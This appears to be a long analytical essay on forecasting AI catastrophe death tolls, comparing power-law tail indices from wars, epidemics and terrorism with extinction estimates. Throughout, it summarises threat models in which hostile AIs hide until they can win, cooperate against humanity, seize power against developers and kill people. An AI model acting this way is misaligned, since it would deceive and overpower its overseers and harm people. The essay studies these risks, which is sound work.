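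Nuclear deterrence also has a threshold, since two countries can avoid war for decades and then lose tens of millions of people in a day. But deterrence depends on the victim's ability to strike back, and fear of retaliation gives both sides a reason to stop after a few explosions. The argument about AI, by contrast, assumes a victim that can't retaliate. Zvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, expects that sufficiently strong AI could overturn nuclear deterrence. He also thinks countries might go to war to prevent a rival from reaching superintelligence. Such a war could kill a tenth of humanity before any superintelligent AI existed, and like other wars, it could stop at any death toll.

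### What the argument has to assume

The all-or-nothing conclusion follows only if the AI is much stronger than everyone who might resist it, stays hidden until it can win, and is indifferent to whether anyone survives. Critics differ in which of these assumptions they reject.

A commenter on *AGI Ruin* denies that AI would be far stronger than people. The commenter expects AI services to be numerous and modular, each only marginally more powerful than what came before. The first ones would also join a civilisation that already coordinates and shares knowledge, so their advantage over people would be much smaller than people's advantage over other animals. If that is right, a conflict might last a long time between opponents of similar strength, with many chances to stop partway.

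Yudkowsky answers the point about numbers in his essay. He expects that twenty superintelligent AIs with different goals would cooperate with one another and not with humanity. One reader added that AIs could read each other's source code, and so trust each other more deeply than people can. Another replied that early AIs may not be able to share their mental states unless developers build in that ability. The dispute is unsettled, and Lawfare's review of the book lists whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

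Karnofsky thinks AIs with roughly human abilities would be dangerous too. If he is right, the overall risk is larger, but the case for an all-or-nothing outcome is weaker, because a struggle with such AIs would look more like a war than like Yudkowsky's one-second attack.

The blogger titotal (2024) argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that hostile AIs would not all stay hidden until they could win. The title refers to a video-game player who charges in before his team is ready. In titotal's simplest simulation, a thousand hostile AIs each estimate how many years they must prepare before they are likely to defeat humanity. The right answer is 10 years, and the estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 years. The most overconfident AI attacks first, typically after about 3.8 years. With only ten AIs, the first attack typically comes after 7.5 years, which is still too early.

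Each estimate in this model is as likely to be too low as too high, so the chance that none of n AIs attacks early is 1 in 2^n. That is one in eight for three AIs and about one in a thousand for ten. These figures assume that the AIs make independent mistakes. Copies of a single model might all make the same mistake, which would give people far fewer early attacks to learn from. titotal concedes that the reasoning fails if an AI improves from harmless to world-destroying almost at once, but considers that extremely unlikely.

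Even if titotal is right, the early attacks may not fill much of the gap in Dickens's distribution. In the post's scenario, the worst of them kills several thousand people. A toll of 8,000 is 100,000 times smaller than a 10 percent loss. Such attacks would disprove the claim that AI kills everyone or no one, but they would barely change Dickens's one-in-a-thousand estimate.

AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* questions whether an AI could safely be indifferent to human survivors. It argues that if everyone in something like today's society suddenly died, the AI would probably doom itself as well, because its computers would still need electricity, spare parts and repairs, all of which now depend on human workers. Yudkowsky assumes that a sufficiently capable AI would first build up power independent of human infrastructure. If so, its need for workers would delay the attack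 but not make it less complete.

An AI might also spare people because it cared about them slightly. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so an AI that could use the rest would give up very little by leaving the planet habitable. The all-or-nothing argument therefore works only if the AI has almost no concern for people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say in *Resources for Chapter 5* that AI is unlikely to care about humans "even a small amount" and that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. They consider everyone's death overwhelmingly more likely than survival, but say that their book's title doesn't express complete certainty.

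Kovarik and colleagues examine the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction, but they take no side on whether it is true. They treat how much optimisation extinction would require as a separate question. An AI that defeated humanity and then pursued its goals less relentlessly might leave some people alive.

Dickens's odds of 60 to 1 imply that such an AI is very unlikely. If one in ten AI disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity left survivors, and the chance of extinction stayed at 6 percent, the chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone would be 0.67 percent, nearly seven times his estimate. The implied power-law index would still be only 0.046, far below any index in the war studies.

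## The case that AI could also kill many people but not all

Some researchers who worry about AI takeover put the chance of survivors much higher than even one in ten. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, posted in autumn 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of causing extinction and would kill around half of all living people on average. By takeover he means AIs seizing effectively all power against their developers' intentions. People could also use AI to start a pandemic or a war that leaves most of humanity alive. On this middle view, a single power law omits the extra risk of extinction from a takeover, while an all-or-nothing distribution ignores outcomes in which some people die but not all.

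### Takeovers that leave survivors

Most of the extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial expansion that makes the Earth uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and would use less than a billionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually reach. Even a very weak motive could therefore be enough for the AIs to spare people. They might care slightly about people, or others might offer them something in return for sparing people. Those others could include aliens whom the AIs meet later, and partners in "acausal trade", in which agents that can never communicate cooperate by predicting each other's choices.

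Greenblatt puts the chance that the AIs have some motive to keep people alive at perhaps 85 percent and the chance that this motive isn't enough at 20 percent, which leaves about a 70 percent chance that it saves people. The motive might not be enough if the AIs are impatient, if they are competing too hard to accept any delay, or if they never act on such a minor goal. After some small adjustments, he gives a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. An AI with only a slight motive might also wreck the environment but keep some people alive in shelters.

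AIs might also kill people to gain power. Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs would be more likely to do this because they would find it harder to gain power otherwise. He also thinks failed takeover attempts could kill many people. He guesses that if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill about 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. He adds a 4 percent chance of extinction because an AI might actively want people dead. Together with the risk from industrial expansion, these give about a 23 percent chance of extinction, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of takeovers, he expects an average of 35 percent of people to die.

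He gives no probability for a 10 percent loss, but his figures put limits on it. Let r be the share of takeovers short of extinction that kill at least a tenth of humanity. The average loss in such takeovers is highest if these kill nearly everyone and the rest kill just under a tenth, so

0.35 ≤ r + 0.1 · (1 − r)

and r is at least 0.28. The chance that a takeover kills at least a tenth of humanity is then at least 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.28, or 46 percent, and at most 100 percent. If a takeover does kill that many, the chance that it kills everyone is between 25 and 55 percent, and the implied index is between 0.26 and 0.60. For Dickens's AI disasters the corresponding chance is 98 percent. The top of Greenblatt's range matches the corrected war index of 0.60, but only if every takeover kills at least a tenth of humanity, and he thinks the fighting might kill almost no one.

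His definitions make the comparison less exact. He counts extinction within 300 years of a takeover, so part of his 25 percent could fall outside a ten-year forecast. He also counts some fates in which the body survives, such as forced changes to the brain that the person would consider as bad as death.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI from human feedback, also separates takeover from death. In 2023 he estimated a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 percent chance of a takeover that kills most humans within ten years of powerful AI arriving. Most people would therefore survive about half of the takeovers he imagined. He thought survival depended mainly on whether AIs cared at least a little about humans, and he warned that his percentages were very rough, with only half a significant figure.

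Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of takeover at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and wrote that "most people could die" if humans permanently lost control of superintelligence. Two months later he told an interviewer that the risk of takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If the chance of a takeover that kills most people is still half the chance of any takeover, as in his 2023 estimates, the 15 percent would mean roughly a 7.5 percent chance of such a takeover. Because that figure is for most people dying rather than extinction, it can't be used to calculate an implied index.

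We can learn even less about the size of a disaster from some of Christiano's public statements. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports his view that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in his audience. But a person's risk depends on the average share of humanity killed, so it is the same whether there is a 50 percent chance of extinction or a disaster is certain to kill a random half of humanity. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, also quotes him giving a figure of "maybe 20 percent" for the next year, but that covers people who are "dead or enslaved" or whose lives are disrupted by collateral damage.

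Commenters on Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* mostly disputed the claim that humans would survive if an AI cared about them slightly. One compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1 percent of the budget on apples. An AI that slightly valued the Earth might likewise always find something better to do with the resources. Greenblatt replied that by caring slightly he meant being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, however much that billionth could be used for, and that people often behave this way. He thought even relatively utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The main uncertainty is whether AIs would resemble people in this respect, and nobody in the exchange had evidence that settled it.

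Another reader thought that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would kill nearly everyone to prevent a counterattack. Greenblatt pointed out that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that early mass killing could provoke a stronger response. He also asked whether killing 90 percent of people would improve an AI's chances more than killing 30 percent. If killing fewer people were enough to end organised resistance, an AI would have less strategic reason to kill everyone, and in some takeovers the killing would stop partway.

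After this discussion Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something as bad to them, to about 35 percent. He put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at about 25 percent. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) similarly groups the death of all humans with the death of almost all. Counting a disaster that killed 99.9 percent of humanity as extinction lowers the implied index.

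### Disasters without a takeover

In 2023 Christiano gave a further 9 percent chance that most humans would die for reasons other than a takeover, such as more destructive war or terrorism. He told a reader who asked about his definitions that he had loosely treated this as close to the chance of extinction from the same causes. His 9 percent is therefore weak evidence for partial disasters, though it is easier to imagine these causes killing only some of humanity than a takeover by superintelligent AI doing so. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also separates harm by people who use AI from harm by AI that escapes control.

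AI might help a small group engineer a pandemic with less expertise than they would otherwise need. As the disease spread, frightened people would avoid each other, governments would close borders, and many survivors would gain some immunity. Laboratories might also develop vaccines or treatments. These effects tend to get stronger as more people die. In the growth model from the previous section, the stopping rate s therefore rises relative to the growth rate g, which makes the largest pandemics rarer than a power law predicts.

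In a nuclear command system, an AI might mistake a harmless signal for an attack or recommend a launch before anyone could check its reasoning. The explosions would mainly kill people in the countries at war, and leaders might still be able to stop after the first exchange. If everyone in ten cities of 10 million people each died, humanity would lose only about 1.2 percent of its population. A 10 percent loss would probably require a much larger war, or a famine after smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. Famine could spread to neutral countries, but food stocks, hardier crops and distance from the worst cooling would save some people.

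With autonomous weapons, the supply of willing soldiers would no longer limit war. Armies would still need factories, fuel and ammunition, all of which an enemy can attack. Governments also usually fight to gain territory or force a surrender, and have little reason to continue once they succeed. These limits would weaken if the weapons acted faster than leaders could negotiate, or if no one could recall them.

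A failure of electricity, water or transport kills more slowly, through thirst, cold, hunger and untreated illness. That gives repair crews time to work. Manual controls, local stores and separate regional networks can keep people alive in the meantime. Far more people could die if many countries relied on the same AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that shared models and infrastructure can make failures happen together, and a pandemic that kept repair crews at home would add to the damage.

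The same paper treats extinction separately from severe disaster because people are scattered and live in different conditions, so some may adapt. Anyone arguing that a disaster would kill everyone must explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail, with separate evidence for each. The paper gives no probabilities, but an invented example shows how such barriers affect the index. Suppose a disaster has killed a tenth of humanity and extinction would require three more barriers to fail, each with a 50 percent chance of failing. If they fail independently, extinction follows in one case out of eight, and the implied index is 0.90. If a single cause would make all three fail together, extinction follows in half the cases, and the index falls to 0.30.

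### A power law with a lump on extinction

A mixed distribution combines a curve for partial disasters with a separate probability of extinction:

S(x) = q + a · (x / 0.1)^(−k)

Here q is the lump, a is the probability of a loss of at least 10 percent under the curve for partial disasters, and k is that curve's tail index. The formula applies to losses from some minimum size up to x = 1. It adds the two risks and ignores the small chance that both occur in the same period.

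As an illustration, suppose that a is 5 percent, k is 1 and q is 6 percent. These values are not anyone's forecast. They give

S(0.1) = 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11

S(1) = 0.06 + 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.065

implied k = log10(0.11 / 0.065) = 0.23

The chance of a 10 percent loss is 11 percent and the chance of extinction is 6.5 percent, which gives an index of 0.23. (If the two risks are independent and may overlap, the totals are 10.7 and 6.5 percent and the index is 0.22.) On the curve alone, 10 percent losses would be ten times as likely as extinction, but with the lump they are only 1.7 times as likely. Someone who saw only the index of 0.23 might conclude that this person expects a very heavy tail, although the partial disasters have an index of 1.

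Two people can also reach the same low index for different reasons. In the table below, the second row has a lower chance of partial disasters than the example, while the third has the same chance of them but a larger lump.

| Case (k = 1 throughout) | 10 percent loss from the curve, a | Lump on extinction, q | Total, 10 percent loss | Total, extinction | Implied index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
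| Example | 5 percent | 6 percent | 11 percent | 6.5 percent | 0.23 |
| Fewer partial disasters | 1.8 percent | 6 percent | 7.8 percent | 6.2 percent | 0.10 |
| Larger lump | 5 percent | 17 percent | 22 percent | 17.5 percent | 0.10 |

The index depends only on the ratio between the two totals. Their difference is more informative, because it is the probability of losing at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone. It is 1.6 percentage points in the second row and 4.5 in the third. For Dickens it is 0.1 points, so his very low index does reflect a belief that a partial disaster is unlikely.

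Even the difference between the two probabilities doesn't determine the shape of the curve, since two probabilities aren't enough to determine three unknowns. Totals of 11 and 6.5 percent also fit a curve with an index of 0.60 and a 6 percent chance of a 10 percent loss, plus a lump of 5 percent. A single power law with an index of 0.23 and no lump fits them too.

A third probability, that of losing at least 1 percent of humanity, can help distinguish these possibilities. The single power law gives 19 percent, while the original example gives 56 percent by simple addition, or about 44 percent with the Poisson formula, which allows for several disasters in the same period.

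### Objections from both sides

A defender of the power law can object that the lump is what's in dispute. In the example, the curve alone gives a 0.5 percent chance of extinction, and the other 6 percentage points come from an assumption about superintelligent AI. Anyone could add a similar lump for any feared technology, and no one could disprove it with records of smaller disasters. Grilo, who put the chance of extinction over the decade below one in a million, would have to set q at almost zero.

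Greenblatt's estimates also support the power law somewhat. The mixed formula treats every event in the lump as certain to kill everyone, but he expects most takeovers to leave survivors. If takeovers have a 6 percent chance of causing extinction and his ratios are right, the chance that a takeover kills at least a tenth of humanity is between 11 and 24 percent. The corrected power law gave 24 percent for the same chance of extinction. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's account of takeovers should therefore spread much of the lump over smaller death tolls, which might give something close to Grilo's corrected curve.

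Someone who expects AI to kill either nearly everyone or almost no one would object to spreading probability across the outcomes in between. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin gives these middle outcomes less probability than Greenblatt does. He gives a 29 percent chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny, powerless remnant, an 8 percent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent. Even if every outcome in the 8 percent group killed at least a tenth of humanity, his estimates would imply a power-law index of at most 0.11.

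Levin thinks people would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil, so an AI would either lose early or exterminate them to remove the threat. He also expects defences to hold until they suddenly collapse. In a pandemic, for instance, deaths can jump more than tenfold once hospitals overflow and drug factories close. He compares this pattern to fatal airliner accidents. About half of them kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. The comparison is imperfect because passengers all go through the same crash, whereas people on different continents may face very different conditions. An AI that controlled the whole planet would remove much of the protection those differences provide.

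Yudkowsky can also accept the partial disasters without giving up his view of superintelligent AI, because he already accepts that someone could engineer a pandemic with the help of a weaker system. He would then disagree with the example only about the sizes of a and q. According to *The Problem* (2024), the research scientists at his institute, MIRI, expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Someone that pessimistic might put q at 80 percent. If the chance of a 10 percent loss from partial disasters stayed at the example's 5 percent, the implied index would be only 0.02.

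## What past wars, epidemics and attacks say about the index

Both Grilo's power law and the mixed distribution need a tail index for disasters that kill only part of humanity. Nobody has measured one for AI, so it has to be estimated from other disasters. The published exponents below are density exponents unless called indices, and a density exponent minus 1 is the tail index.

### Wars

Clauset's fit for wars between states from 1823 to 2003 has the most publicly available detail. Its tail index is 0.53, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.76. If the curve held up to the size of the whole human population, that interval would imply that a war that killed at least a tenth of humanity had a 17 to 43 percent chance of killing everyone. Clauset also tested whether a power law was plausible by generating artificial sets of wars from the fitted curve and measuring how far each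 set differed from its own best fit. About 78 percent of them differed by more than the real wars did, so he had no reason to reject the curve.

The method of fitting can matter as much as the data. In 1998 Roberts and Turcotte fitted an exponent of 1.28 to 119 wars between 1495 and 1973, and one of 1.4 to a second catalogue of 118 wars between 1816 and 1980. Newman fitted 1.80 to the second catalogue. Exponents of 1.4 and 1.80 correspond to tail indices of 0.40 and 0.80, so the same wars give a conditional extinction chance of either 40 or 16 percent. Roberts and Turcotte estimated the slope from groups of five neighbouring points, while Newman used maximum likelihood, which is more reliable. The two fits also seem to start at different war sizes. In 2007 Clauset and colleagues also used maximum likelihood, on 115 wars from 1816 to 1980, and reported an exponent of 1.7 with an uncertainty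 of 0.2. The index is then roughly 0.5 to 0.9, a range that includes both Newman's value and Clauset's later one.

The corrected mean of 0.60 comes from an informal review by the researchers Stephen Clare and Rani Martin, which is also the source of Grilo's figure of 1.60. Most of the review's seven sources use the same catalogue, the Correlates of War, so they are not independent measurements.

Braumoeller's estimates, which helped to show that 1.60 could not be a tail index, cover three death tolls, so they can also be used to check whether his curve fits a single power law. He gives any one war a 1 in 100 chance of matching the First World War's toll of about 10 million battle deaths, and a 1 in 200 chance of reaching about 33 million, twice the toll of the Second World War. Those two chances imply an index of 0.58. Between 33 million and 8 billion deaths, his estimates imply an index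 of 0.51, which is close enough to 0.58 for a single power law. Both are well below 1.

Clare used these chances to estimate the risk of an extinction-level war before 2100. He assigned a 35 percent probability to the view that the risk of war has not changed since 1945, and 65 percent to the view that it has fallen.

- If the risk has not changed, a new war starts every two years, which makes 38.5 wars in 77 years. Clare doubled Braumoeller's chance of extinction to 6 in 10,000, because wars also kill civilians. The total is 2.3 percent.
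- If the risk has fallen, Clare assumed 80 percent fewer wars, each half as likely to reach extinction. That gives 0.23 percent.

The weighted average is 0.95 percent, which he reported as about 1 percent.

Most of the gap between the two views comes from how often wars begin, and that frequency cancels out of the conditional extinction chance. Much of the debate about whether war is in decline therefore matters little for the index. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel count 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011 and find that new ones began much less often after 1950. If that were the only change, k would be unchanged. A change in k itself would be hard to detect, because in simulations with 50 wars drawn from a curve with an exponent of 1.7, the estimated exponent was below 1.6 about 15 percent of the time.

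Their count is far above Clauset's 95 because the Correlates of War list of interstate wars leaves out civil wars and, before 1920, wars involving powers that Britain and France did not recognise as states. The list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. An index estimated from that list describes only interstate wars, fought largely by European states and their rivals.

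### Epidemics

In 2024 Grilo fitted power laws to epidemic deaths between 1500 and 2023, using a catalogue that Marco Marani and colleagues published in 2021. He spread each epidemic's deaths evenly over the years it lasted, added up the deaths in each year and divided by the world's population. By his count, epidemics killed at least 1 percent of humanity in each of 14 years, and at least 10 percent in two of those years. Those two counts alone give an index of log10(14/2), or 0.85.

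His fitted lines vary far more than that, depending on how many years he included. The line through the eleven worst years gives an annual extinction chance of 0.08 percent and an index of about 0.76. With only the six worst years, the chance drops to about one in a million and the index rises to 3.5. With the two worst, the index is about 32 and extinction is practically impossible. Grilo thought the worst years should count most but two points were far too few. He concluded that a pandemic could cause extinction, whereas his similar analyses of wars and terrorism had made extinction look astronomically unlikely.

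The sample is even smaller than it seems, because the ten worst years fall in just four periods (1519–20, 1545–48, 1576–78 and 1770). Old World diseases reaching the Americas caused many of the deaths in the first three periods, and no large population today is isolated the way the Americas were.

The two years above 10 percent also depend on a correction for unrecorded deaths. Grilo assumed that the catalogue captured 4 percent of deaths in 1400 and 10 percent in 1700, percentages he took from his analysis of wars. For 1520 this means multiplying the recorded deaths by almost 16, which implies that about a fifth of humanity died in two years. Without the correction, neither year would reach 1 percent in Grilo's data. Steinhardt, in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, estimates that the Mexican smallpox epidemic of those years killed 6 million people, or 1.3 percent of the world's population.

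Another analyst of the same catalogue preferred a power law with a cut-off, which starts as a power law and then falls faster. Under a pure power law, the catalogue would contain more pandemics as severe as those of 1918 and 2020 than it does.

### Terrorist attacks

Terrorism has much more data and a thinner tail. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, a 2007 paper by Clauset and colleagues, covers 9,101 attacks between February 1968 and June 2006, and fits an exponent of 2.4 to the roughly 547 that killed at least 12 people. The tail index is one less, 1.4, so in that range an attack that reaches a given death toll has only a 4 percent chance of reaching ten times that toll. The paper finds that the deadliest attacks lie on the same curve as smaller ones.

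However, when researchers fitted the terrorism curve separately around each year, the exponent drifted between about 1.75 and 2.75. The index therefore ranged from 0.75 to 1.75, and the conditional extinction chance from 18 percent down to 1.8 percent. At its lowest, the terrorism index was no higher than some of the indices for war.

*Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* reports that the worldwide curve combines several power laws with different exponents. In such a mixture, the heaviest tail accounts for a growing share of events as they get larger. Suppose that half of all attacks at the minimum size come from groups with an index of 1 and half from groups with an index of 2. Attacks by the first groups would outnumber attacks by the second by ten to one among attacks ten times as deadly, and by a hundred to one among those a hundred times as deadly. A single index fitted to all the attacks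 would then underestimate how often the largest ones happen. Estimates of AI-caused deaths could have the same problem if accidents, misuse and takeovers each had their own curve.

### All causes together

Steinhardt's catalogue covers wars, epidemics, famines, forced labour and natural disasters. Seventeen of the events each killed at least 1 percent of humanity in less than a decade: eight famines, five epidemics and four wars. His rates fall roughly as 1/r, where r is the share of humanity killed, so the tail index is about 1. At these rates, a 10 percent loss happens about once every five centuries.

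Wars alone would take longer to cause a loss that large. Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile* reports that Clauset's median forecast is 1,339 years until a war with a billion battle deaths, about an eighth of the people alive today.

No event since 1500 has killed 10 percent of humanity. The worst, the Second World War, killed 3.1 percent. The table in Steinhardt's draft lists only two events above 10 percent, the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century (14.9 percent) and the Black Death in the fourteenth (27.2 percent). The rate for 10 percent losses therefore comes from Steinhardt's curve rather than from a count of events since 1500.

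Two events out of 17 is close to what an index of 1 predicts. But maximum likelihood, which uses the size of every event, gives a higher figure for the same table:

k = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / 0.01) = 17 / 12.46 = 1.36

The standard error is k/√n, or 0.33, so an index of 1 is still possible. The estimate is above 1 because ten of the 17 events killed less than 1.5 percent of humanity. Using only the eleven events since 1500 raises the estimate to about 2.7, with a standard error of 0.8.

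Neither period is clearly the better guide. Chroniclers were probably more likely to record the largest ancient disasters than the smaller ones, which would make the long catalogue's tail look too heavy. The shorter catalogue is more complete but is weak evidence about rare events. Even if the index were 1, there would be a 31 percent chance that none of eleven such disasters killed 10 percent of humanity.

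### How the unit of counting changes the index

Clauset counts deaths per war, Grilo counts them per year, and Steinhardt counts them per event, for events that lasted less than a decade. A war that killed 1 percent of humanity every year for ten years would count as one 10 percent loss under Clauset's method and ten 1 percent losses under Grilo's. Grilo prefers years because losing the whole population in one year is extinction, whereas a very long epidemic could kill as many people as were alive when it began without causing extinction, because births would replace them. For a ten-year forecast about AI, the relevant figure is the total for the decade, which neither Clauset's nor Grilo's method gives directly.

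The index can be much higher for events within a war than for whole wars. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) looks at events such as single attacks or battles and finds exponents spread around 2.5. The typical index is therefore 1.5, two or three times as high as for whole wars. Someone who thinks of an AI disaster as a single attack would expect a smaller share of disasters to become very large than someone who thinks of it as a long conflict made up of many attacks.

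Dividing deaths by world population can also change the index, k, because the population grew. The world had 815 million people in 1769 and 2.27 billion in 1939, so a death in 1769 counts for 2.8 times as much as one in 1939. The index goes up or down depending on whether the largest disasters came early or late. If the population had stayed constant, the division would only change the scale, and k would be the same.

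Clauset does not divide war deaths by world population. Doing so would mean assuming that more people in Canada make a war in Yemen proportionally deadlier, and he sees little evidence for this. The argument about AI concerns shares of humanity, so anyone who applies his index to it has to assume that the index for numbers of deaths also holds for shares.

Newman and the 2007 paper use another measure, battle deaths as a share of the warring countries' combined population. By that measure, the most intense war since 1816 was the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, which killed about 5 percent of the people in the four countries involved. The war devastated Paraguay, but it killed only a tiny share of humanity.

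Most war studies count only soldiers killed in battle. The Second World War had 16.6 million battle deaths and about 70 million deaths in all, roughly 4 times as many. For the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, Spagat and colleagues compare about 100,000 battle deaths with a total in the tens of millions, at least 100 times as many. If the ratio of total deaths to battle deaths were constant, the index would be the same for both, but the ratio varies so much that getting an index for all deaths requires refitting the curve.

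### Other curves that fit as well

A power law can pass a test without being the best description of the data. In a 2007 paper, Clauset and colleagues compared it with several rivals by checking which curve made the observed events more probable. One rival was the lognormal, a curve for quantities whose logarithms follow a bell curve. For both wars and terrorist attacks, the lognormal and the power law with a cut-off did slightly better than the pure power law, but the differences were small enough to be chance. They could confidently rule out only the plain exponential. Of the paper's 24 data sets, which also include city populations and earthquakes, only the frequency of English words clearly favoured the power law over every rival.

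Small samples explain much of this. In the paper's simulations with 100 or fewer data points, the test typically failed to reject a power law even when the points came from a lognormal or exponential distribution. Clauset's fit uses 51 wars, which is within that range.

The choice of curve affects the index even within the range of the data, because a lognormal's tail gets steadily steeper and so has no single index. The paper's example lognormal has an index of about 0.85 at a size of 15 and about 1.35 at a size of 150, yet a sample of 100 points from it looks roughly straight on logarithmic axes. The tail in Steinhardt's catalogue also gets steeper. The rates in *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* imply an index of 0.6 between losses of 0.1 and 1 percent, and 1 above that. Missing records of smaller disasters could cause some of this steepening.

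The generalised gamma, a more flexible curve, fits the full set of 95 interstate wars clearly better than a power law does. But Clauset claims a power law only for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, so this is a weaker objection to his claim than it sounds.

### Which record is a fair comparison for AI

One could object that AI is a technology, so it is more natural to compare it with technological disasters than with wars, epidemics or attacks, and that by this comparison it looks harmless. Steinhardt considered including technological disasters in his catalogue but left them out because they had killed far fewer people. He notes that no technology has caused a catastrophe on his definition, and infers that merely being a new technology cannot put AI far above the historical rate.

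The objection is a good reason to doubt a 6 percent chance of extinction, but it doesn't help to choose an index. A record with no large disasters suggests that they are rare, without showing how often a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill everyone. Anyone who starts from Dickens's 6 percent already assumes that AI is unlike earlier machines. To choose an index, they have to judge which kinds of disaster an AI disaster would resemble.

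Steinhardt answers by looking for features that past catastrophes share. Apart from natural events that were already vast, he finds that harm reaches a global scale mainly through self-replication, as with germs, or coordination, as with armies. AI systems can copy themselves and adapt to new data, and developers can train them to coordinate. He also thinks they may seek power. On these grounds, AI belongs with epidemics and wars more than with boilers and aircraft. A weakness of this method is that it starts from the catastrophes. Most germs and organised groups have never killed 1 percent of humanity, so sharing their features does not show that AI is likely to.

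His other comparison is with the extinction of animal species, which is closer to what people like Dickens fear. Predators rarely wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey become scarce. Humans escaped both limits by spreading to places where animals had no defences against them and by eating many kinds of food. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, 26 of the 33 mammal species over a tonne died out, compared with 23 of the 215 species between 10 and 50 kilograms. Steinhardt attributes most of the losses outside Eurasia to humans. A superintelligent AI that didn't depend on people would resemble those hunters in some ways. But the figures cover only extinctions, not populations that lost a tenth of their members and recovered, so they don't provide a tail index.

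For more limited disasters, the best comparison depends on the cause. An engineered pandemic would probably be most like past epidemics, although its designers could choose traits that natural germs rarely combine. An attack by a small group with AI-designed weapons is closest to terrorism. For autonomous weapons used by governments, the index for interstate wars seems more suitable than the one for civil wars. Clauset and colleagues' study of escalation found that civil wars with more than about 500 battle deaths a year tend to shrink, perhaps because rebels run short of people and money, while states can tax, conscript and call on allies. An AI confined to a few data centres might face limits like a rebel group's, but one that controlled factories might not.

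None of these records is a fair comparison for a takeover by superintelligent AI, because every war in them was fought between humans and germs can't plan. Dickens can reasonably reject them for that case, but he has less reason to do so for weaker AI systems, which would kill people with the same weapons and diseases as before.

The table shows how much the results depend on the choice. It uses the Poisson formula to convert a 6 percent chance of extinction over ten years, and every row assumes that the power law holds up to extinction.

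| Source and data | Tail index | Conditional extinction chance | Implied chance of a 10 percent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and Turcotte, wars 1495–1973 | 0.28 | 52 percent | 11 percent |
| Roberts and Turcotte, wars 1816–1980 | 0.40 | 40 percent | 14 percent |
| Braumoeller, chances per war | 0.51 | 31 percent | 18 percent |
| Clauset, interstate wars 1823–2003 | 0.53 | 30 percent | 19 percent |
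| Clare and Martin, mean of seven works on war | 0.60 | 25 percent | 22 percent |
| Clauset and colleagues, wars 1816–1980 | 0.70 | 20 percent | 27 percent |
| Grilo, eleven worst epidemic years 1500–2023 | 0.76 | 17 percent | 30 percent |
| Newman, wars 1816–1980 | 0.80 | 16 percent | 32 percent |
| Steinhardt, all causes, 1/r curve | 1.00 | 10 percent | 46 percent |
| Steinhardt's 17 events, maximum likelihood | 1.36 | 4.4 percent | 76 percent |
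| Clauset and colleagues, terrorist attacks 1968–2006 | 1.40 | 4.0 percent | 79 percent |
| *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, events within wars | 1.50 | 3.2 percent | 86 percent |

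## Whether the curve can be carried all the way to extinction

No disaster in Steinhardt's catalogue killed much more than a quarter of humanity, so a forecaster has to extend a fitted curve well past the data to estimate the chance of extinction. Two curves that give the same probabilities for wars of every size on record can give probabilities of extinction that differ by a factor of billions. Some researchers expect the true curve to fall faster than a power law as it nears extinction. Others think the largest disasters have different causes from smaller ones and happen more often than a power law predicts.

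### Why the curve might fall faster

A power law has no upper limit. It makes a rise from 8 billion to 80 billion deaths as likely as a rise from 800 million to 8 billion, although only about 8 billion people are alive. With an index of 0.60, a quarter of extinction-level wars would kill more than 80 billion people. This is Grilo's main reason for thinking that power laws overestimate extinction. The real curve has to reach zero by the time everyone is dead, so he expects it to start dropping more steeply before then.

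That is plausible, but it doesn't necessarily follow. The impossible wars could stand for wars so destructive that they would have killed 80 billion people if there had been that many. All their probability would then count towards extinction, and the formula 10^(−k) would need no correction.

Statisticians who don't want to assume a power law from the start often use the generalised Pareto distribution, a family of tail curves. They choose a high threshold and look only at how far each event exceeds it. The chance that an event above the threshold exceeds it by at least w is

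(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ, the shape, sets how quickly the tail thins out.

- If ξ is positive, the tail approaches a power law with k = 1/ξ.
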